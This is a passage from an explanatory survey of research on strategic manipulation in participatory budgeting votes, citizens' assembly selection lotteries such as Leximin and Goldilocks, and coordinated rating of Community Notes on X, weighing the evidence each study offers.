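In a laboratory, researchers can assign preferences, which avoids the problem of not knowing them. For *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) recruited 120 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe, who voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Half the sessions used the mean rule, which averages the five proposals, and half used a median rule, which takes the middle amount proposed for each project and scales the three amounts to add up to 100.

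Under the mean rule, the best tactic is usually to exaggerate. Someone who wants 60 units for a project and expects the average to be lower should propose 100. Only about 6% of participants' votes under this rule were sincere. When participants did not know each other's ideal allocations, the sincere share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

The median rule also let a participant gain by lying in two of the four sets of ideals, but the lie was much harder to find. In one set, a participant's ideal was 20, 20 and 60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If she proposed 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians became 10, 10 and 30, which doubled to exactly her ideal, but nobody discovered this.

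Still, only 19% of the votes under the median rule were sincere, even though honesty was part of the most obvious equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles. Many of the insincere votes neither helped nor hurt the people who cast them, because those people could not have improved the result anyway. Some participants said in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others. An insincere vote is therefore weak evidence of effective strategy, even when the researcher knows exactly what the voter wanted.

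Puppe and Rollmann's experiment suggests that people find simple tactics and miss complicated ones. Leaving a close rival off the ballot under the greedy rule is fairly simple. Free-riding under Equal Shares is probably harder, because the voter has to predict which projects will win without her vote. However, the participants were paid according to the result and voted in groups of five, where every vote changed the result under the mean rule. A resident who is one of 30,000 voters has much less reason to work out a tactic, though a campaign could do it for her.

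### What proposers could gain

The people who propose projects make their choices before anyone votes. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) models the choice of a project's cost as a game. Each project has a fixed set of supporters, who vote for it whatever it costs, and a minimum cost below which the city cannot deliver it. The model assumes each proposer knows all the votes and asks for as much money as possible without losing, because more money buys a better project. The paper looks for Nash equilibria, sets of costs at which no proposer could do better by changing only her own.

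Under the greedy rule, the proposer of the project with the most votes asks for the entire budget and gets it. In the first example, A's proposer could raise its cost from 60 to 100, leaving nothing for C. If a city instead ranked projects by votes per unit of cost, the equilibrium costs would be proportional to votes, as long as the minimum costs were low enough. The proposers of A, B and C would then ask for about 39, 38 and 23. Under Equal Shares, no project can win if it costs more than its supporters' combined shares of the budget, so the leading project cannot take the rest.

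An earlier version of the paper, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2024), applies the model to real votes, chiefly the Kleine Wereld vote and a 2022 vote in Wesoła, a district of Warsaw. For each project, the researchers calculated the highest cost at which it would have won, with the votes and all other costs unchanged. Under the greedy rule, the most popular projects could have won at far higher costs, while most of the others would have lost at almost any price. The researchers then simulated proposers adjusting their costs one at a time over 10,000 steps, and the most popular project ended up with all the money.

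These calculations measure what proposers could have gained, not what they intended. The wide margins suggest, if anything, that the proposers of popular projects asked for less than they could have got. They may not have known how popular their projects would be, or they may have asked for what the work cost. Some cities also cap the cost of a project, and some voters may reject one that looks too expensive. The 2024 version comes closest to describing observed behaviour when it remarks that some cities have projects such as "improvement of infrastructure in areas X, Y, and Z". A proposer might combine three areas to collect votes from all of them, but a city may also find one contract easier to manage than three.

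A proposer with several ideas has a further choice, which is whether to submit them all. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting*, give an example with a budget of €75,000 under the greedy rule. A parks group and a cycling group each have three possible projects:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Park 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 |
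| Park 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 |
| Cycling 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| Park 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 |
| Cycling 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 |
| Cycling 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 |

If both groups submit everything, Park 1 wins along with all three cycling projects, and the parks group gets €50,000. If the parks group withholds Park 1, its most popular project, the city can fund both of its other parks, and the group gets €60,000. The cycling group's total then falls from €24,000 to €10,000, but it can recover €4,000 by withholding its own most popular project. Residents then get neither group's most popular project.

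To see how often such opportunities arise, the researchers took 187 real elections from Pabulib with at most ten projects each and randomly assigned the projects to between two and five imaginary proposers. In most games, no proposer could gain by withholding projects. Under the greedy rule, submitting everything was an equilibrium in 133 of the 187 games with two proposers and in 130 of the 140 with five. In the remaining games that had an equilibrium, strategic submission reduced the number of voters who got at least one project they approved by an average of 16% to 18%, compared with everyone submitting everything.

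The random assignment matters because a real parks group would own projects that appeal to the same people, so its opportunities might be more or less common than these figures suggest. The model also assumes that proposers know how residents will vote, although a poll would be enough for most purposes. *Project Submission Games* found that strategies based on 1% of the ballots usually did at least as well as submitting every project. As with costs, the study calculates opportunities and does not observe intent. Published data could hardly reveal intent, because a project that a proposer withheld never appears on a ballot.

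### How schools win votes

Schools often have both a project to propose and hundreds of families to vote for it. *Udział placówek oświatowych w budżetach obywatelskich* (Pięta, 2022), a study of educational institutions in Polish participatory budgets, counted their winning projects in two cities. In Płock, projects connected with schools and preschools made up 28 of the 49 winners in the budgets for 2020 to 2022, including 11 of the 15 in the 2022 budget. In Łódź, they made up 55 of 235 winners in the 2018/2019 edition and 73 of 261 in the next.

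Those 73 projects cost more than 20 million złoty, almost 40% of the money available. If Łódź spent the whole amount, the average winning school project cost roughly 1.7 times as much as the average for the other winners. This fits the prediction that proposers with many supporters can ask for more money, but school projects may also cost more because they involve more expensive work, such as renovating a gym rather than planting a flower bed.

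Tarnów, in southern Poland, had an even more lopsided result in the third edition of its participatory budget. According to Radio Kraków's *Budżet obywatelski w Tarnowie rekord i niesmak*, the ballot had 54 projects, and 13 of the 15 winners were repairs or building work for schools and preschools. Pupils and their families collected between 718 and about 2,500 votes for each of these. A school with 500 pupils could reach the middle of that range without outside support if every pupil and two parents per pupil voted. Polish law makes this easier because it bars councils from setting a minimum voting age. Pięta notes that in principle even newborns have a vote.

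Turnout in Tarnów was higher than in the European Parliament election, but almost 7,500 of about 34,000 votes were invalid. Some voters left out their identification number or signature, and some ballots were signed by children, who had apparently misunderstood their teachers' request to pass the forms on to their parents. The children's signatures are better evidence of organised voting than the list of winners, because they show how the ballots reached voters. They also suggest that the schools organised the voting clumsily and lost some of the votes they had collected.

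These counts do not show how many school projects won because of mobilization. That would require knowing how many school projects lost and how many votes the winners would have received without a campaign. Parents are a large part of any town, and many might have voted for a new playground anyway.

After the 2019/2020 edition, Łódź moved all school projects from the neighbourhood lists to a citywide pool. According to Pięta, only a dozen or so won in the next edition. A few hundred parents can easily decide a neighbourhood vote, but in the citywide pool each school had to compete with all the others and with projects that appealed to the whole city. Schools also lost access to the neighbourhood money, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the earlier wins depended heavily on competing within neighbourhoods, and not just on how much residents wanted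 to repair schools.

### Whether mobilization is legitimate

The main argument for the schools is that their supporters are residents with real needs. Henryk Słomka-Narożański, then the deputy mayor of Tarnów, told Radio Kraków that playgrounds and sports pitches tend to lose out to bigger problems in the ordinary city budget, and that residents had now shown they wanted them. Pięta concedes that campaigning is a normal part of any vote. He adds that taking part can teach pupils about citizenship, which is useful because the youngest adults are the least likely to vote in elections.

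Critics reply that schools have an unfair advantage and that the money is meant for other things. One Łódź resident wrote in the city's survey that he had submitted ideas since the first edition, but they could not compete with the support schools get from parents. He said he would not take part again until the city excluded schools, clinics and preschools. Others pointed out that the city is already obliged to maintain its schools, and that most residents cannot use a renovated classroom. In 2019 Poland's Supreme Audit Office agreed with the critics on a legal point, concluding that only residents, not institutions, may submit projects. Under that rule, a head teacher could still submit a school's project as an individual resident.

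The complaint about unequal resources is well supported. Schools have daily contact with hundreds of families, which few individuals can match. There is less evidence that school victories drive other people away. Pięta raises this as a possibility for future research, and the resident who promised to boycott the vote is one person. Participation has fallen in some places. Marczewska-Rytko (2026), in *Electronic Communication Tools in Participatory/Civic Budgeting*, reports that the number of voters in Warsaw dropped from 172,395 for the 2016 budget to 89,807 for the 2019 budget, but her figures do not show why. Low turnout, whatever its cause, makes any organised group more powerful.

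The strongest objection is to schools rewarding pupils for votes. In 2013, a school in Płock reportedly gave pupils extra points for behaviour if their parents handed in completed ballots. In Tarnów, some pupils were collecting votes partly to improve their behaviour grade. A Łódź resident recalled a secondary school pupil who said his class would get a day off if he collected enough signatures. The Łódź account is second-hand, and nobody has counted how many schools offer such rewards. But a pupil who depends on the school for grades cannot easily refuse, and a vote that a parent casts to help a child's grade is weak evidence of what the parent wants the city to build. A city could forbid such rewards, and ballot boxes inside schools, without restricting ordinary campaigning.

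A city's choice of voting rule also affects how much an organised group can win. Suppose 1,000 parents vote as a bloc among 10,000 voters. They can take the whole budget under the greedy rule if no other project attracts 1,000 votes, but they control only a tenth of it under Equal Shares. They still gain by recruiting more voters, since each one adds a share, but they cannot spend other voters' shares. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, held four controlled votes with 1,800 participants and found that results depended heavily on turnout under the greedy rule but were stable under Equal Shares even when most people stayed away. Results under Equal Shares could still change if turnout were one-sided, however, because if only parents from one school vote, they control all the shares.

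## Theory and tests on real volunteer pools for citizens' assemblies

In participatory budgeting, a group gains power by bringing more people to vote. This works less well for a citizens' assembly, because each extra volunteer gets only a chance of a seat. It is simpler for a volunteer who badly wants to take part to give false answers on the form organisers use to fill their quotas. Researchers have calculated how much she could gain and have simulated such lies on data from real assemblies. There is much less evidence about how often volunteers lie.

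### How a false answer wins a seat

Organisers usually set quotas on gender, age, ethnicity, education and some measure of political opinion, according to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025). Some British organisers have recruited by people's votes in the 2016 EU referendum or by their concern about the environment (Involve, *3. Representative*).

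Flanigan and colleagues show why this matters with an example of a climate assembly, using numbers from a real selection. The organisers invite 1,000 households to join a ten-member panel on climate policy. In the population, 20% of people are less concerned about climate change, so the organisers reserve two seats for them and eight for people who are more concerned. Only four of the 100 people who volunteer are less concerned.

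A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats, so her chance is 8/96, or about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four people for two seats, and her chance is 2/5, or 40%. Her false answer lowers the chance of each of the four honest people in that group from 50% to 40%. If the lottery picks her, the panel has nine more concerned members instead of eight.

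The damage grows if others also answer falsely. In this example, a false answer improves a person's chances of selection until 16 of the 96 have given one. By then 20 people claim to be less concerned, everyone in the pool has a 10% chance, and the four of the 20 who are telling the truth can expect 0.4 seats between them. A simple draw of ten names out of 100 would give them the same, so the quota achieves nothing, even though the panel looks balanced judging by the reported answers.

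### Why no lottery can remove the incentive

As long as the pool is skewed and the organisers insist on the quota, changing the lottery cannot solve this problem, because people who give the scarce answer will still have better odds. Any lottery that always fills the two and eight seats, and treats people who give the same answers alike, has to give each of the four less concerned volunteers a 2/4 chance of selection and each of the other 96 an 8/96 chance. Equal chances for everyone would remove the reason to lie, but the less concerned would then hold 0.4 seats on average instead of two.

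The argument fails if organisers can verify the answers, but they cannot verify beliefs, as Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia point out in *Mini-Public Selection* (2023). Keeping the quotas secret would not help much, because census figures are public and volunteers can easily guess that people who care less about the climate sign up less often.

Flanigan and colleagues measure manipulability in three ways, each based on a different motive for lying. All three measures assume the worst case, in which the volunteers who lie know the whole pool and the selection rule and choose the most effective lie.

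| Measure | What it records | One liar in the climate example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The largest rise in a liar's own chance of a seat | From 8% to 40% |
| External | The largest fall in an honest volunteer's chance | From 50% to 40% |
| Composition | The most seats, on average, that liars can gain for one group | 0.4 seats |

Internal manipulability matters most if people simply want to attend. A campaigner would care more about the panel's composition, since she may not mind which of her allies gets a seat.

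### Leximin, Minimax and Goldilocks

Many different lotteries can satisfy quotas on several attributes, so organisers have to choose one. A widely used rule called Leximin finds the lottery that maximises the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected, then the second-lowest chance, and so on. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that at least 40 assemblies have used one of the fair selection algorithms that computer scientists developed. In AI research, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used Leximin to draw a panel of 145 people from a pool of AI raters, with quotas on seven attributes, so a rater's false profile could distort that panel too.

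Leximin protects people who would otherwise have almost no chance, but it can reward a liar enormously. A small version of the example in Flanigan and colleagues' proof shows how. Suppose a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five people who are concerned about the climate and five who are not. The 100 volunteers are:

- 60 concerned graduates;
- 20 unconcerned graduates;
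- 20 concerned non-graduates;
- no unconcerned non-graduates.

If everyone is honest, the concerned graduates have no chance of being selected. All the unconcerned volunteers are graduates, so the five unconcerned members fill all the graduate seats.

Now suppose one of the 60 claims to be an unconcerned non-graduate. A panel that includes her needs only four unconcerned graduates, which leaves a seat for one of the other 59 concerned graduates. Those 59 have the lowest chances in the pool, and the only way to raise their chances is to put her on the panel more often. Leximin therefore puts her on every panel that could be drawn. Her chance rises from zero to 100%, while each of the 59 gets 1.7%.

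Flanigan and colleagues prove that this can happen in pools of any size, and that members of a group of liars can each be certain of a seat, together taking up to almost half the panel. They prove the same for Nash Welfare, a rule that maximises the geometric mean of everyone's chances of selection. Both rules give a lot of weight to low chances and hardly any to high ones.

Minimax instead makes the highest chance of selection as low as possible. In the example, it cuts the liar's chance to 24% but leaves each of the other 59 concerned graduates with only 0.4%. In all eight real pools that Flanigan and colleagues studied, a nearly identical rule left at least one volunteer with no chance at all. If a rule regularly excludes the same kinds of people, they have a good argument that the assembly does not represent them.

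Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which avoids chances that are too high or too low. It chooses the lottery with the smallest value of

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The average chance is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers, and γ sets how much weight low chances get. Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1, which makes the score 2 if everyone has the same chance and higher otherwise. In the graduate example, the average is 10%. Leximin's lottery scores 10 + 5.9 = 15.9, and Minimax's scores 2.4 + 24.8 = 27.2. The lottery with the lowest possible score, 15.4, gives the liar a 77% chance.

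That is still a large reward for lying. The advantage of Goldilocks over Leximin becomes clearer in a pool of 1,000 with the same proportions:

| Rule | Liar's chance, 100 volunteers | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Lowest chance, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 0.17% |
| Goldilocks | 77% | 24% | 0.04% |
| Minimax | 24% | 2.5% | 0.004% |

The example is harsher than the conditions under which Baharav and Flanigan prove their guarantees for Goldilocks. Every honest volunteer must be able to appear on at least one valid panel, which was true of all nine real pools they studied, and every combination of answers in the pool must be reasonably common. Under these conditions, if c people in a pool of n lie together, each can gain at most on the order of √c/n. With Leximin, the gain can be on the order of c/n. If a fixed share of volunteers lies, the possible gain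 therefore shrinks as the pool grows under Goldilocks but may not shrink under Leximin.

### Tests on real pools

To find out whether these problems arise outside constructed examples, Flanigan and colleagues simulated a single liar in each of their eight real pools. They tried three strategies:

- changing one answer to whichever false answer helps most;
- giving the most underrepresented answer to every question;
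- copying the profile that has the best odds when everyone is honest.

They also enlarged each pool by duplicating its members until there were at least 100 volunteers per seat. Copying an existing profile became less useful as the pool grew, because the number of people who really had that profile grew too. Under Leximin, the other two strategies stayed highly effective even in the largest pools. Nobody in any of the eight original pools had the most underrepresented answer to every question, so a person who claimed all those answers would have been unique, like the false non-graduate in the example.

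Claiming to belong to underrepresented groups is also the strategy an ordinary volunteer is most likely to think of. She needs only a rough idea of which groups rarely volunteer, without access to the software or the list of volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues note clear patterns across real assemblies in which groups are underrepresented.

An organiser can estimate the risk of manipulation before the draw. For each group, Flanigan and colleagues divide its share of the population by its share of the pool, then subtract the smallest ratio from the largest. In the climate example, the ratios are 20/4 = 5 and 80/96 = 0.83, a difference of about 4.2. In the real pools, the difference ranged from 3.2 to 15.3. Even under the rule that resembles Minimax, a liar could gain more, relative to the average chance of selection, in pools with a larger difference.

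Baharav and Flanigan used nine anonymised pools, some of which may be among the earlier eight. In seven of them, the lowest and highest chances that Goldilocks gave any volunteer were both within 10% of the best possible. In its worst pool, Goldilocks's highest chance was 1.38 times the minimum the quotas allowed, compared with 3.5 times for Leximin. They also simulated a volunteer who lied by claiming whatever traits were underrepresented. She gained far less under Goldilocks in two of the three pools they report. In the third, the quotas guaranteed some volunteers a seat, and Goldilocks improved only once the pool was twice as large.

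Quotas had this effect in four of the nine pools. If a quota requires someone from a group with only one volunteer, that person gets a seat under every selection rule, so changing the software does not discourage people from falsely claiming to belong to that group.

These tests measure how much a volunteer could have gained by lying, but they don't show whether anyone lied. Duplicating the pool also assumes that a second mailing would attract the same mix of people as the first. A larger mailing might bring in a few people with rare combinations of answers, who would compete with the liar for her seat.

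### Choosing at random among all valid panels

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This maximises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is. The method is easy to explain to the public because it is equivalent to drawing names from a hat, putting them all back if they break a quota, and repeating until a valid panel appears. Repeated drawing would take far too long in practice, so the software uses a faster method based on counting the valid panels. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools.

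De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, as the pool grows, the most a volunteer can gain by lying falls in proportion to the average chance of a seat, which is the fastest rate any rule can achieve. Unlike Minimax, the method also gives some chance of a seat to everyone who could be on at least one valid panel.

The proof requires the pool to contain plenty of every type of person needed for some valid panel. Otherwise, no rule that treats similar people alike can help. In the counterexample, a panel needs exactly one rural member and the rest urban, but almost all the volunteers are rural. With 30 seats, 30 urban volunteers and 270 rural ones, an honest rural volunteer has a 1/270 chance of being selected, or 0.4%. If she claims to be urban, her chance rises to 29/31, or 94%. Recruiting more rural volunteers lowers an honest rural volunteer's chance further.

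Even where the proof applies, it guarantees little for pools of realistic size, because the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of seats. For a panel of ten, if each required type makes up slightly more than a tenth of the pool, the bound is about ten billion times the average chance. The method probably does much better than that. In the graduate example, the liar's chance is 85% with 100 volunteers, 28% with 1,000 and 3.6% with 10,000. Under Goldilocks, the liar's chance is slightly lower in the two smaller pools but higher in the largest, at 7.7%.

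De Azevedo and Gölz reported the highest and lowest chances of selection in their real pools, but did not simulate volunteers lying. In the 47 pools that every method could handle, the highest chance averaged 91% under maximum entropy, 96% under a slightly modified Goldilocks and 98% under Leximin. The lowest averaged 3.4%, 7.7% and 8.0%, respectively. Under all three rules, at least half the pools had a volunteer who was practically certain of a seat. Real quotas are often so tight that the choice of rule makes only a modest difference to the largest reward available to a liar.

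### What practitioners report

The evidence that volunteers lie is mostly anecdotal. Baharav and Flanigan summarise what people who run these lotteries have told them. Volunteers who misreport usually seem to want a better chance of being selected or more seats for their own side. They tend to claim membership of more marginalised groups, which are usually underrepresented in the pool, and to choose identities that are hard to verify or challenge. They appear to act alone, although Baharav and Flanigan think this could change if assemblies become more politically important.

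This fits the theory well, since it is close to the strategy of claiming whichever traits are underrepresented. But Baharav and Flanigan do not name any assembly, give a count or explain how the organisers recognised the lies. Published cases that name the assembly are hard to find. The best-known breach, in which an Irish recruiter found members through friends and family, did not depend on members lying about themselves.

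Organisers are also more likely to notice a lie about age than a lie about opinions. If a member who claimed to be 22 looks 50, someone will probably ask questions. If a member who claimed to be unconcerned about the climate argues for drastic cuts in emissions, she may have lied, or the experts may have persuaded her, which is one of the purposes of an assembly. Confirmation calls, like those RED C made to recruits in Ireland, mainly test whether people remember what they said. Coordinated lying would be even harder to detect, so the impression that people act alone is weak evidence that they do.

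Some false answers may not feel like lies. Concern about climate change is a matter of degree, so a volunteer who is fairly concerned could choose a lower level because she suspects it will help her get selected, and she may even persuade herself that the answer is accurate.

### Remedies and what they cost

Replacing Leximin with Goldilocks is probably the easiest improvement, since it requires no new volunteers and no change to the quotas. It may slightly reduce the chances of the people least likely to be selected. In the nine pools, Goldilocks gave them between 70% and 100% of the best chance the quotas allowed.

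Larger pools reduce the gain from lying under every rule discussed here except Leximin and Nash Welfare, and Flanigan and colleagues estimate that even doubling current pools would help substantially. In the climate example, where the rule makes no difference, tripling the pool to 288 more concerned and 12 less concerned volunteers reduces a more concerned volunteer's chance of a seat to 2.8% if she is honest and 15% if she lies. Her gain from lying falls from 32 percentage points to about 13. But lying still makes her more than five times as likely to get a seat, so someone determined to attend has as much reason to lie as before.

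A larger pool also protects the panel only if the number of liars stays roughly the same. If four of the 96 more concerned volunteers lie, they can expect one of the two reserved seats. Organisers would have to send three times as many letters to triple the pool, and if twelve of the 288 more concerned volunteers then lied, they could still expect one seat.

Making the pool less skewed addresses the cause more directly. If 20 of the 100 climate volunteers were less concerned, as in the population, a false answer would slightly reduce a person's chance of selection. Better invitations may help. In a field experiment in Austria, Bechtold and Gangl (2024) found that the standard letter drew a group that was unrepresentative in locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them. A letter stressing that the assembly needed different opinions attracted more applicants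 and made the assembly more representative on this trait. It is less clear whether similar wording would attract people bored by the topic, since they may not read the letter.

Organisers can also loosen a quota. Suppose the climate panel needs between one and three less concerned members instead of exactly two. A rule that makes the chances as equal as possible will reserve only one seat for the less concerned group, half as many as before. A false answer then raises a person's chance from 9% to 20%, instead of from 8% to 40%. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia warn that a lottery may always choose the bottom of a range. They suggest also requiring the average panel to match the population, but in this example that would restore the full incentive to lie.

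Another option is to use quotas only for attributes that organisers can check, such as age and address, but this would exclude some of the most useful ones. Organisers can't verify how a British volunteer voted in 2016, because the ballot is secret. They also can't verify that a volunteer lacks a degree, although a certificate would prove that she has one. Less educated people are often the scarce group, so graduates can raise their chance of selection by leaving their degrees off the form.

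Checks may also discourage the people the quotas are meant to bring in. Assos and colleagues found that in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, the young, the least educated, those in insecure housing, and members of indigenous and racial minority groups dropped out more often. Someone without a stable address would probably find it hard to prove where she lives. Some organisers respond to dropouts by recruiting extra members from these groups, which makes false claims more attractive. In the climate example, a third reserved seat would raise the liar's chance from 40% to 60%.

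The simplest way to stop people lying about their opinions is to set no quotas on opinions. When Flanigan and colleagues removed the most skewed attributes from one real pool, the gain from lying fell quickly under every rule except Leximin. However, quotas on the most skewed attributes also change the panel most. Without the opinion quota, the climate panel would have a 65% chance of including none of the less concerned volunteers. A quota would probably do better than that even if several people cheated. With four liars among the 96, for example, the honest less concerned volunteers can still expect one seat between them.

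The effect of dropping a quota also depends on the selection rule. De Azevedo and Gölz left out one attribute's quotas at a time and calculated how likely the panel was to meet them anyway. In many cases, the usual software for Leximin had no chance of producing a panel that did, because it draws from a small set of panels and none of them happened to meet the dropped quotas. Maximum entropy draws from all the valid panels, so it always had some chance, though sometimes a tiny one. An organiser who drops an opinion quota to discourage lying therefore also has a reason to stop using the standard version of Leximin.

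## Rating records from Community Notes

Community Notes has better records than citizens' assemblies because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that scores them. Outsiders searching these records have found one group of accounts that probably worked together, several public appeals to vote notes down, and much partisan rating that may involve no coordination.

### What X publishes

By December 2025, the public Community Notes files covered about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). In one record from the 2024 British election campaign, a contributor rated a note helpful on 26 June at 20:06:52 UTC (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024). The note accused the Conservative press office of posing as a fact-checking service. The record has a code of 64 letters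 and digits in place of the contributor's name. The same code appears on that person's other ratings, so an investigator can follow one anonymous rater over time.

The files do not contain the network addresses or device details that could link several accounts to one person. They also don't identify who wrote the post under discussion, so investigators have to find that elsewhere. Nudo and colleagues could match only about 10% of the ratings to posts by authors with a known party leaning.

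### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

The best-documented case of apparent coordination comes from Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. It found five accounts that tried to remove notes from Conservative Party posts during the 2024 general election. The accounts regularly submitted "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post is not misleading, sometimes with identical text. They also rated down 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

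The campaign covered 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. Notes on these posts disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Some of the group's attempts failed. Some of its objections were correct, so a few of the notes it opposed may have deserved to disappear.

Nobody outside the group knows who ran the accounts. One person may have controlled all five, which would make this a fake-account attack. It may also have been five party workers or supporters who agreed on targets, which would be brigading. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer Indicator's questions.

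Before the election, the campaign group Best for Britain counted 73 posts by accounts of the governing Conservative Party that had received notes, compared with 15 by the official opposition. This gave party operatives a motive to vote against notes, but it also gave ordinary Conservatives a reason to think the system was unfair and do the same.

It is hard to say how many notes the group removed. Notes on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts disappear more often even without a campaign, so a comparison with the average across X would exaggerate the group's effect. A fairer comparison would use notes on other British politicians' posts from the same weeks. That comparison could still mislead if the group chose notes that were already close to losing their status.

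Five accounts could plausibly have made a difference, though. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives figures that imply about 32 ratings per displayed note in the four hours before and after it first appeared, only two or three of them from people who usually disagreed with the note's writer. Another five hostile ratings would roughly triple the opposition from that side. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also suggest that a small minority can suppress the notes it targets.

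### Telling coordination from shared opinion

The 97% figure is weak evidence of coordination. Five Conservatives who had never communicated could still appear to be working together. If each rejected 97% of the critical notes on their party's posts, there would be an 86% chance (0.97 to the fifth power) that all five would reject any such note they all rated.

Partisan rating is common enough to be a serious problem. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) recounts that contributors to the early version of the system tended to rate notes by members of their own party as helpful. X adopted its bridging algorithm partly to limit this effect.

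Concentrating on one party's posts is not unusual either. Nudo and colleagues estimated that the number of different authors a rater covers levels off at about 428 as ratings accumulate, compared with 970 when authors are shuffled at random. The most active tenth of raters were also the most polarised, and mostly favoured Republicans. A few accounts that spend an election rejecting notes on one party's posts may therefore just be enthusiastic supporters.

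Identical text is better evidence, because people who agree rarely write the same sentence by chance. It is weaker evidence when the sentence is short and common, such as "No note needed, this is an opinion", which many contributors might write independently. A long argument repeated with the same spelling mistake almost certainly has one origin, but one contributor may have copied it from another's note, since all contributors can read proposed notes.

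Accounts that are active in only one campaign are also suspicious, although many people take an interest in politics only at election time. X admits only accounts that are at least six months old to Community Notes, so an account opened after Sunak called the election in May could not have taken part before the vote in July. The two election-only accounts were therefore either ordinary older accounts or ones that someone had prepared in advance.

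Shared opinions are also a poor explanation when the same accounts keep rating the same notes within minutes of each other, at different hours of the day. Investigators can test all these signs by checking how often they occur among other accounts with equally strong views. The case against the five accounts is fairly convincing because it combines repeated text, one-sided ratings and, for two of them, a short period of activity, none of which would be enough alone.

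Identical text may become less common as AI tools spread. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Investigators can exclude these accounts because, as *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) explains, the public enrolment file labels those that X has approved for automated writing. But a person running five ordinary accounts can ask a chatbot to reword each note, which would remove one of the clearest signs in the British case.

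### What happens once a note is visible

Notes attract ratings simply by becoming visible, so a sudden burst of hostile ratings may not be an organised attack. Chuai and colleagues studied this with 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of these notes, but 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and X stopped showing them.

The researchers compared ratings in each quarter-hour before and after a note first appeared. They also used past ratings to identify people who usually agreed or disagreed with the note's writer. The balance in the table is helpful ratings minus unhelpful ratings in each quarter-hour.

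| Immediate change when X displays a note | Notes that stayed | Notes that later disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | +17.3% | +89.5% |
| Balance among like-minded raters | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Balance among opposed raters | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Across all displayed notes, the number of ratings rose by 39.3%. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for notes that later disappeared. The supporters and opponents of those notes moved further apart, which counts against a note under a bridging algorithm.

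Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposed raters had given after display. Estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed. This suggests that opposed raters contributed to the disappearances, though they supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around display. However, removing ratings from the people most likely to dislike a note will usually raise its score, whether their objections are tactical or sincere. The result is also a change in scores, so it doesn't show how many notes would have stayed up.

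The researchers think that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor notes do, because earlier studies found that the algorithm generally selects accurate ones. They also found that opposed raters turned against notes citing high-quality sources. But chance may also explain some disappearances. X displays a note as soon as it qualifies, so some notes will qualify because their first few raters happened to be unusually favourable, then stop qualifying as more people rate them.

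Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the hostile rating was organised. Their 30.2% is therefore useful as a baseline, not as an estimate of how often gaming succeeds. Anyone who claims that a campaign removed notes has to show that more disappeared than would have done anyway.

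Uncoordinated raters can also have a large effect. About 20% of raters supply roughly 80% of all ratings. When Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the ten most active people and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) were no longer shown. They did not report the effect of deleting the same number of ratings at random, so part of the change may come simply from having fewer ratings. The ten people may be entirely sincere. They have influence because they rate so often, much as an organised school gains influence in participatory budgeting by bringing more voters.

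### Public appeals and the search for foreign operations

Some people openly ask their followers to vote notes down, so investigators know when the appeal was made and which note it targeted. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra did this in March 2025, and the note it complained about disappeared about a day later. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes another case, in which an influencer with more than 100,000 followers called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" and urged them to vote against the note on the claim. Within an hour the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and it later disappeared. The ISD researchers think the appeal probably caused this.

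Their other example is less clear. Jackson Hinkle, one of the users whose posts receive the most notes, asked his followers to vote against notes 24 times in 2024. Half of those posts, about twelve, no longer have a visible note. At the average rate that Chuai and colleagues found, about seven notes would have disappeared without any appeal. The expected number for Hinkle is probably higher, because notes on political posts and on posts by accounts with many followers are less stable. His appeals may have removed a few notes, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

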